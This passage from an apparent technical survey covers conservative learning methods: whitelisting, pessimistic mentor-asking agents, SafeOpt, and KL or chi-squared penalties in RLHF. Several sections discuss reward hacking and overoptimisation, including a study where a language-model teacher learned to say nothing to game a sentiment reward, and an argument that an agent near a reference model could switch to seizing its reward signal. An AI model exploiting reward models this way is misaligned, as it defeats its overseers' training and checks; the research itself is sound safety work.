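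The benefit shrinks as the data includes more failures. In another car simulation, when the data contained no unsafe drives, the full filter classified states as safe or unsafe with 84% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), while the filter for known failures scored 50%, no better than chance. With 500 random drives added, some of which hit the obstacle, both filters scored 97%.

### Permitting only familiar kinds of change

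An agent can also judge an action by the kind of change it causes, whether or not the situation is familiar. Turner (2018), in *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting*, proposed giving the agent a list of permitted changes from one kind of object to another, learned from examples, and penalising every other change. Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box, and a vase is in its path. If no example shows a vase turning into shards, the robot is penalised for breaking the vase, so it has a reason to go around. It can take a route that nobody has recorded, and its designers don't have to think of vases in advance.

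The proposal assumes that the agent sorts objects into categories that match what people care about. If a robot puts a book on a shelf that the book's owner can't reach, the object still counts as a book, so the loss would not appear on the list.

Critics also raised a problem called *clinginess*. If the penalty applies to every unlisted change, whoever causes it, the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing other people from making such changes. For example, it might stop its owner from breaking up an old chair for firewood. To avoid this, the penalty could apply only to changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, but the agent would then need to predict reliably what would happen in that case.

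A whitelist can also be too strict, and a related method lets the agent ask a person about a small number of changes that aren't on it. Turner expected whitelisting to help in the short to medium term but doubted it would work for much more capable systems. One commenter took this to mean that it might work for housecleaning robots but would stop helping at some level of capability between those and superintelligence.

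### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that decides for itself when to ask for help. It starts with a large set of possible world models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number β.
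2. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy with the highest score.
3. It draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates the reward from letting the mentor act.
4. If that estimate beats the pessimistic score by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic score is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

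If an agent has four models with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and β = 0.95, it considers the first three. An untried action worth 0.9 in the first two models and 0 in the third has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers a familiar action worth 0.5 in every model. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the untried action.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program can detect it within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by an action of its own is at most

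(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The model μ_E is a copy of the true world in which all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens, and w(μ_E) is its prior probability. Until E happens, the copy and the true world make identical predictions, so no observation before then can make the copy less probable relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor choose.

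Nobody has to describe E to the agent or know that it is dangerous. But if w(μ_E) is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. For events with a prior below 1 − β, the bound does not limit the risk. An agent that avoided every new event could not act at all, since every moment is new in some respect. The theorem also applies equally to good events, such as the first cure for a disease.

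Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the chance of it asking the mentor falls towards zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The agent does more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward, and the agent comes to choose the better one more than half the time. Since the theorem exempts events that the mentor causes, it protects only against disasters that the mentor would avoid.

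Computing all this is impractical. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to its planning horizon. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ sequences. They describe the agent as tractable only for very simple sets of models, and offer it as a guide for approximations.

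### How often the agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the set of world models with an assumption about similarity. At each step the agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every step. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

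Most guarantees in learning theory only require the average loss per step to shrink. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps has an error rate of only 1%, but it won't survive if one of those mistakes is fatal. Plaut and colleagues require the agent's probability of surviving all the steps to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

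Their similarity assumption, called *local generalisation*, is

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. In words, using the mentor's answer from a similar situation costs at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two. The measure of distance has to reflect what matters. Photographs of a railway crossing with its warning light on and off may differ by only a few pixels, but the right actions are opposite.

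With L = 1 and a perfect mentor, using an answer given for a situation 0.001 away could add a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each time. Doing this at each of 1,000 steps could bring the total risk to 63%. Keeping the total to 1% over the same number of steps would require distances of about 0.00001, so the longer the agent operates, the closer its precedents have to be.

Similarity alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class simple enough to learn.

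One such class is "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres", with d unknown. If the mentor brakes at 20 metres but not at 40, the agent has to ask only about distances in between, and ten questions, each halving the gap, narrow it to about 2 centimetres. An adversary could force the agent to keep asking by always placing obstacles inside the remaining gap. For classes like this one, the theorem therefore assumes that situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated at any point.

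In a follow-up by Plaut and co-authors, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent must also earn reward in an environment where some moves can't be undone. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Under similar assumptions, its average shortfall in reward goes to zero, and the number of questions still grows more slowly than time.

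### Extending the permitted set from its border

An agent with no one to ask can test settings just inside the limit of what it knows to be safe and use the results to move that limit. NOAM, the planning agent described earlier, explored by trying actions that might fail. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, aims for no failures, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a small four-rotor drone.

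The designer supplies at least one setting known to be safe. After each test, SafeOpt updates a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error range for every setting, including untested ones. It then permits a new setting a if some permitted setting z satisfies

l(z) − L · ‖z − a‖ ≥ 0

as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) states the rule. Here l(z) is a low estimate of the safety margin at z, and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change between settings. This limit on the rate of change, called *Lipschitz continuity*, is the smoothness assumption that the method needs.

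For example, the warehouse robot might measure its stability as a margin that is 1 at 3 metres per second and falls steadily to zero at 4, where the robot starts to tip. If the designer sets L to 2 and there is no measurement error, the robot may try 3.5. The margin there is 0.5, which permits 3.75, and the next step permits 3.875, so the robot gets ever closer to 4 without tipping. If the designer sets L to 0.5, which underestimates how quickly the margin falls, the first calculation permits 5 metres per second, and the robot falls over at that speed.

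SafeOpt needs a measurement that gives warning before a failure. The robot's original log would not work because it recorded only parcels delivered, and deliveries rise right up to the speed at which the robot falls. A later version of SafeOpt does not need a stated L and relies only on the Gaussian process, which has its own assumptions about smoothness.

Among the permitted settings that might be the best or might enlarge the permitted set, SafeOpt tests the one it is least certain about. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains why a method needs both goals. A method that looked only for the best setting could stop expanding the set before it reached a better setting outside it, while one that tried only to expand the set would keep measuring the border long after the set had stopped growing.

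The 2016 paper proves that the permitted set must grow after a limited number of tests, unless growth is impossible at the chosen accuracy. But the set grows only outwards from the starting point. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling sound waves in combustion systems, points out that SafeOpt may miss safe regions separated from the one it starts in. If a robot wobbled dangerously between 4 and 5 metres per second but ran smoothly at 6, SafeOpt would never try 6.

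### When stopping or asking is itself a risk

Stopping is also an action, and its effects may be as unfamiliar as those of any other. Kang and colleagues' hopping robot could stand still under the strictest threshold, and its training data included experts coming to a stop. Their method rejects standing still, like any other action, if the data don't support it. An aircraft's data would contain no examples of standing still in mid-air, so its filter would have to steer towards a familiar landing instead.

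Seo and colleagues' filter checks the fallback policy before using it. If the fallback action is also unfamiliar, the robot halts and should call a person. In their tests, the Jenga robot kept working when the target block had a new colour, and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. The rule doesn't check whether halting is safe. Halting is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, but an arm that halts while supporting a loose block may have to hold it until someone arrives.

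Cohen and Hutter's model and that of Plaut and colleagues both assume that the mentor chooses an action within the same time step, so nothing happens while the agent waits for help. The mentor must also be able to handle the situation the agent has reached. The 2024 analysis compares the agent and mentor on the situations the agent meets. If the agent enters a position that even the mentor can't survive, both have the same chance of survival from then on. The analysis is therefore informative only if it counts entering such a position as a catastrophe.

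A designer can treat "ask and wait" as an action that takes time, record its results from many starting points, and use a look-ahead filter to check whether the agent still has time for it. The agent then adjusts its behaviour well before it meets anything unfamiliar. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres before the driver has control. If the car's sensors detect unfamiliar conditions only 100 metres ahead, it has to stay below 20 metres per second, even on a familiar road.

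## Keeping language models close to a reference model

Developers of language models also restrict training to familiar behaviour, but they use another model instead of a dataset to judge what is familiar. A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt and whose action is the response, written one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The reward model is reliable mainly for responses like those people compared, so too much optimisation produces poor text with a high predicted reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*, and it has the same cause as model exploitation.

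The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is often the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the objective as

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the predicted reward and β the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), over responses y from π

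The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. It is measured in *nats* because it uses the natural logarithm. Training programs usually calculate the log-ratio for each token and add up the results.

### The price of a rare response

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, any policy that ever produces it has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. The KL penalty is therefore a support constraint, like the ones BCQ and BEAR use for robots. But language models give almost every string of tokens some probability, however small, so the penalty is almost never infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the reference model can produce every response.

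A KL penalty still discourages rare responses, but only weakly. Suppose the reference model gives some response once in a million tries. A model that always gives that response has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the divergence would be only 20.7 nats.

Whether the model pays that price depends on β. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the policy that maximises the objective:

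π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the one-in-a-million response earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0, the best policy gives it 2.2% of the time when the penalty β is 0.1. Halving β to 0.05 raises this to 99.8%.

Training can also concentrate a model's divergence from the reference model in a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which the reward depends only on whether a model's final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the reasoning adds to the KL penalty at every step, while changing only the answer tokens adds little and earns the same reward. The penalty therefore favours keeping the usual reasoning and changing only the final answer.

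### The same divergence, different risks

Developers can also optimise without any training. *Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Many papers give its KL divergence from the reference model as

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and not, as those papers had it, the exact value. If the reference model has only two responses and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to contain any repeats.

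Best-of-N sampling makes a response at most N times as likely as it is under the reference model, so best-of-1,000 gives a one-in-a-million response at most 0.1% of the time. A trained model with the same KL divergence from the reference model, 5.9 nats, could give that response 48% of the time. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids any particular rare behaviour.

### Why an imitator leaves too much room

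The reference model is usually a predictor of human text, and a model that stays close to it isn't necessarily close to the people it predicts. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a small probability because it can't rule the action out. If the trained model sometimes takes that action, its KL divergence from the reference model may be only a fraction of a nat, while its divergence from human behavior is infinite.

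Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap matters most in novel situations. They study an idealised *Bayesian imitator*, which assigns a starting weight to every computable hypothesis about how some trusted people act. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, which halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for the hypothesis.

For any hypothesis about how the people behave, and any event E that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis that predicts the same behaviour until E happens and reward-maximising behaviour from then on. Records from before E fit both equally well. If the second hypothesis needs a program 20 bits longer (an illustrative figure; a real program could need many more), it keeps about a millionth of the first's weight. Once E happens, an agent can switch to maximising reward, and its KL divergence from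 the reference model will increase by at most about 13.9 nats in total, however long it continues.

Cohen and Hutter's mentor-based agent planned for the worst plausible world model. It was cautious about untested actions because some plausible model fit all past observations but predicted a bad outcome from those actions. An imitator instead averages over its hypotheses about the demonstrator. If one of them fits past behavior but predicts different behavior in new situations, the average gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would not take. A language model kept close to that imitator can then take those actions with little penalty.

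More training data hardly helps. The extra program length depends on how simple the reward function and the event are, and on one number that sets the target reward. With more data, some simple events will have occurred, but there are always others that have not. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

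The result is alarming only if behaviour with near-maximal reward is bad, for example because the agent could get that reward by taking control of its reward signal, and if the agent is capable enough to find such behaviour. Nobody can run the idealised imitator, so whether an agent kept close to a real language model could also behave this way is an empirical question.

### A teacher that stops talking

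To test this, Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a small sentiment model. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a good strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

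The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation can hold many such replies if both sides stay silent. The teacher with a 20-nat limit used much of it on the first few empty lines. Further silence then used little of the limit because the reference model gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the reference model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of those with the 10-nat agent.

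For the 10-nat agent to be as close to real people as it is to the model that imitates them, about one human conversation in 22,000 would have to feature a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Cohen and colleagues find that implausible, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total budget lowered the divergence per token, but silence became no rarer for the 10-nat agents and more common for the 20-nat ones. The total divergence over a whole episode is therefore the quantity to monitor.

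The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little. The results support the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour while diverging little from it. The experiment didn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

### An imitator that refuses to guess

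The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives reply A 90% and reply B 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then chooses A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If a third plausible hypothesis gives B 0%, the imitator never chooses B.

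If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, which was not true of the ordinary imitator. The infinite penalty also applies again, because the imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so a policy that might take such an action has infinite divergence from the imitator. The probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero over time.

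No one knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model, or even how to approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards a good approximation, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

### Charging more for rarity

Other researchers keep the ordinary reference model and make the penalty steeper by using the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. The table compares the two divergences for a model that always gives the same response.

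| Reference model gives the response | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 6.9 | about 500 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

CQL lowers a policy's predicted value by a multiple of the same quantity, the chi-squared divergence (χ²). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why this penalty suits the problem. If the reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses is ε, its average error on a new policy's responses is at most about ε · √(1 + 2χ²). For a policy that picks evenly from half of the reference model's responses, the bound is 1.4ε. For a policy that always gives a response the reference model gives one time in a million, the bound is 1,000ε, so the predicted reward can't be relied on. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows as the reward model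 becomes less trustworthy, and it gives a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight β of 0.1, a KL penalty can let a response become 22,026 times as likely as it was under the reference model, while a chi-squared penalty limits this to about 11 times.

Huang and colleagues built the idea into *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, χPO, changes one line of DPO. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to baseline summaries.

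| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO does much better in the lower rows, but the same β is a much tighter constraint under χPO, so DPO was in effect far less constrained in those comparisons. The demonstrated benefit of χPO is that a badly chosen β does far less damage.

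*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives the same penalty from a different assumption, that the predicted reward has a correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. A new policy is then certain to beat the reference policy if its predicted reward is more than √(2(1 − ρ²)χ²) standard deviations higher. With ρ = 0.8, a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives one time in a million would need a predicted reward 600 standard deviations higher to have this guarantee.

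In the paper's language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The reference model scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. Training with a KL penalty scored 16.8, and training with a chi-squared penalty scored 16.9. Nearly all of the benefit came from using a penalty, not from which one was used, at least when each had its best setting.

### Doubting the reward instead

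A developer can also make the reward pessimistic without changing the divergence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models, much as MOPO's successors do with world models. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

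In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, both pessimistic scores prevented overoptimisation and improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did noticeably hurt performance. The ensemble therefore allows a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. Like an ensemble of world models, it can't detect a mistake that all its members share.

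Best-of-N has a coverage problem of its own. As N grows, the samples are more likely to include an excellent response, and also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model loves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss relative to a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards of at most 1, the bound is

C/N + ε√N

where ε is again the reward model's typical error, and C is the good policy's average coverage ratio, equal to 1 + 2χ². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.03 for N = 10, 0.20 for N = 100, 0.33 for N = 1,000 and 1.00 for N = 10,000. More computation helps at first and then does harm, and a developer can't easily tell where the turning point is for a given prompt.

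The paper also proves that no method of choosing among the reference model's responses can guarantee a loss below the order of ε√C, about 0.03 in this example, however many samples it draws. The paper's method reaches that limit by applying a chi-squared penalty during selection. It calculates a cut-off from the sampled scores, rejects responses that score below the cut-off, and accepts the others with a probability that rises in proportion to their score. Past a certain point, extra samples no longer change the result.

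On school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers (best-of-N) lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, so pessimism brought no benefit. The comparison used the best penalty weight for the pessimistic method but a fixed number of answers for best-of-N, and many of the other differences were not significant.

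### What happens when the penalty shrinks or disappears

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. In research from 2026, the penalty is optional, particularly where a program checks the answer or another model grades it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) leaves it out by default. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares training with a penalty weight of 0.005 to training without the penalty.

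A weight that small hardly restricts what a model can do. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a model that always gives a response the reference model would give one time in a million loses only 0.07. The penalty can still stabilize training. In the code-reasoning experiments, which rewarded models for their own certainty, it slowed the models' slide into overconfident, uniform output. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that the penalty was indispensable because without it the variety of the model's output collapsed, and eventually its reward did too. Some large-scale training therefore still uses the penalty, though in this case for stability rather than safety.

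In the study of judges, penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did little to prevent reward hacking. Models trained against a judge that scored responses without first reasoning about them still learned to exploit it, as measured by a stronger judge. Coste and colleagues did stop overoptimisation with a large enough weight, but weights aren't comparable between experiments whose rewards have different scales.

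Developers can also loosen the constraint without changing β, by training in rounds and using the latest model as the new reference each time. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that m such rounds have the same effect as a single round with a penalty of β/m towards the original model. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million response would make up 2.2% of the output after the first round and 99.8% after the second.

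Even without a penalty, the original model still limits training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. A response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a million samples. But each update changes which responses the model is likely to produce, so this limit shifts during training, and nothing in the objective keeps the model close to the original.

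For agents that act over many steps, restoring the usual penalty may not be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated diabetes patient, using a predicted reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step stays close to it in each action, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). The best policy with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on actions gave −74.8. A chi-squared penalty on both the situations the policy reached and its actions there gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalizing actions alone is equivalent to penalizing situations and actions together for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two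 to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. A penalty that includes situations is harder to apply because it requires a second network that learns to distinguish the new policy's experience from the reference policy's.

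## Whether the restriction scales to general agents

A language model that works with tools, or a robot that tidies a different house every day, almost never meets the same situation twice, so it has to judge how similar each new situation is to recorded ones. Most of the evidence for methods that do this comes from simulated robots whose state can be described by a few dozen numbers. A general agent has to judge similarity across hundreds or thousands of features.

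### How quickly everything becomes unfamiliar

One lenient rule permits a situation if every measured quantity lies between the lowest and highest values on record. With 100 records, a new value from the same source is equally likely to take any of 101 places in the ranking. Only the first and last places are outside the recorded range, so the value falls inside it with probability 99/101. For k independent quantities, the chance that all of them fall inside is (99/101)ᵏ.

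| Independent quantities | Chance that a new situation is inside every range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.005% |

More data can fix this. With about 9,500 records, the chance for 500 quantities rises to 90%. But the rule is lenient because it ignores combinations of quantities, such as a heavy load with little fuel.

The convex hull that N-SAM uses excludes untried combinations, but it needs far more data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of N recorded points only if N is greater than about 2^(d/2)/d. That is roughly 1,100 points for 30 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

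Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether new photographs fell inside the hull of the million used to train an image-recognition network, which describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they looked at only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the new photographs fell inside. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* concludes that successful networks work outside the convex hull of their training data nearly all the time, so being outside it is weak evidence that a prediction will be wrong. A rule that strictly confined a conservative agent to the hull would therefore forbid almost everything, including most of what its model predicts correctly.

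### Familiar in which description?

One reply is that the quantities an agent measures in the real world are not independent. A robot arm with seven joints may carry 500 sensors, but most of their readings follow from the seven joint angles. An agent could work out these few underlying quantities and use them to judge whether a situation is familiar.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested whether new images lie inside the hull of the training images, using small networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. A second network compressed the activity of the 128 neurons in the last layer before the output, then reconstructed it. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in this smaller space most new images lay inside the hull. Closeness to training examples predicted correct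 answers better than being inside the hull did, which favours the distance and density scores of offline reinforcement learning over N-SAM's hull test.

But the guarantee now depends largely on the compression. With 100 records, a new situation falls within the recorded range of every quantity 85% of the time if there are eight independent quantities, compared with 0.005% if there are 500. The number of records is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from assuming that whatever the compression discarded does not affect the outcomes of the agent's actions.

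Suppose engineers train a network to sort photographs of parcels by size. The network can ignore a "corrosive" label without losing accuracy, so a parcel of acid and a parcel of books may end up with the same representation. Any distance, density or ensemble score computed from that representation will then be the same for both parcels, so no threshold can separate them.

Compression also tends to make things look more familiar than they are. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but none of the eight drawings showed this.

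Training the representation to predict the consequences of actions partly helps, because it then has to keep the information that affects those consequences. The latent safety filters for the Jenga robot use this approach. However, it helps only with consequences that occur in the data. If no recorded parcel ever leaked, the "corrosive" label never improved a prediction, so the representation may still discard it.

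### Concepts that are neither too simple nor too narrow

The same problem arises with goals. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls it the problem of *conservative concepts*. Its example is a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples and then has to make one. If the system learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it may produce a minuscule screwdriver, which is cheap to make and still satisfies the rule. The narrowest rule would count only the original 10,000 objects as screwdrivers, so the system couldn't make a new one.

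*Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website of articles on AI alignment, gives an example with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, and so do "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". An optimiser searching for the largest member can pick an enormous number under the first rule, but nothing above 19 under the second or third. The second rule still admits 9 and 15, which nobody has approved.

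The hope is that good examples can exclude dangers that nobody thought of. To teach a system to make a safe burrito using counterexamples, a designer has to show it burritos poisoned with botulinum toxin, ricin, radioactive iodine, and so on. A system that stays close to five ordinary burritos would avoid all of these without having seen any of them, provided that its measure of closeness accounts for ingredients.

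Taylor and colleagues suggest reducing examples to their important features and generating new objects that match on those features, but they warn that the method for finding the features may have strange edge cases too. They also doubt that "conservative" describes a single natural property. One definition they offer is the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. This resembles the cautious action model in planning, but there the designer lists the possible models in advance, and nobody has such a list for screwdrivers.

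One objection on Arbital is that a good enough learning algorithm will draw sensible boundaries without any special work. Recent evidence partly supports that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 easy questions, each in four closely related versions with, for example, different names or layouts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four versions correctly, four times each, the 18 models ranged from 19% to 92%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. Better models therefore generalise more reliably.

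The remaining errors are a problem for judging safety by similarity. Among the twelve best models, in most question families where a model made any error, it made errors on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly in all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Relying on a model because it had answered three near-identical questions correctly would have let these errors through.

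In 8% of wrong answers, the question's resemblance to a familiar one, such as a well-known riddle, led the model to answer the familiar version and ignore the detail that the researchers had changed.

The benchmark overstates how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. About three-quarters of the errors also involved misreading an image. Still, human intuition would not have predicted where the errors fell, since across 19 types of question, the types people found easiest tended to be the hardest for models.

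### What happens with much more data

Large systems offer a more direct test of whether an agent can learn a difficult task from a fixed dataset. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing and never played the real game during training.

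Dreamer 4 first learns a world model that predicts the next video frames, then a policy that imitates the players. Finally, it practises inside the world model, where the recorded data constrains it. Each imagined run starts from a recorded situation, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitating policy.

Two other choices protect against exaggerated predictions. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on ordinary recordings and left out the extra successful ones, because a model trained on too many successes predicts success too often. The policy update uses only whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected, not by how much. They chose this to balance tasks with different rewards, but it also means that a prediction that is far too high changes the policy no more than one that is slightly too high.

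Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of hour-long episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practicing in the game. Training inside the world model improved on imitation alone, with the largest gains on the hardest steps. These comparisons all kept the KL penalty, so they don't show how much it contributed.

Learning by trial and error is still a much more reliable way to reach a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent of the previous Dreamer version found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it counts training runs in which a diamond was ever found, while the earlier one counts episodes after training.

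Dreamer 4 also helps clarify what "observed" can mean, because it shows that the effects of an action can carry over to a place where nobody has recorded the action, as long as the model has seen video of that place. Minecraft has three worlds, with different landscapes and materials. In one experiment, the model was trained on video from all three, but the recordings included the players' key presses and mouse movements only for the main one. It still learned much of what actions do in the other two. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that came from having the actions for all three worlds. When the model had seen no video from one of the other worlds, its predictions there were poor.

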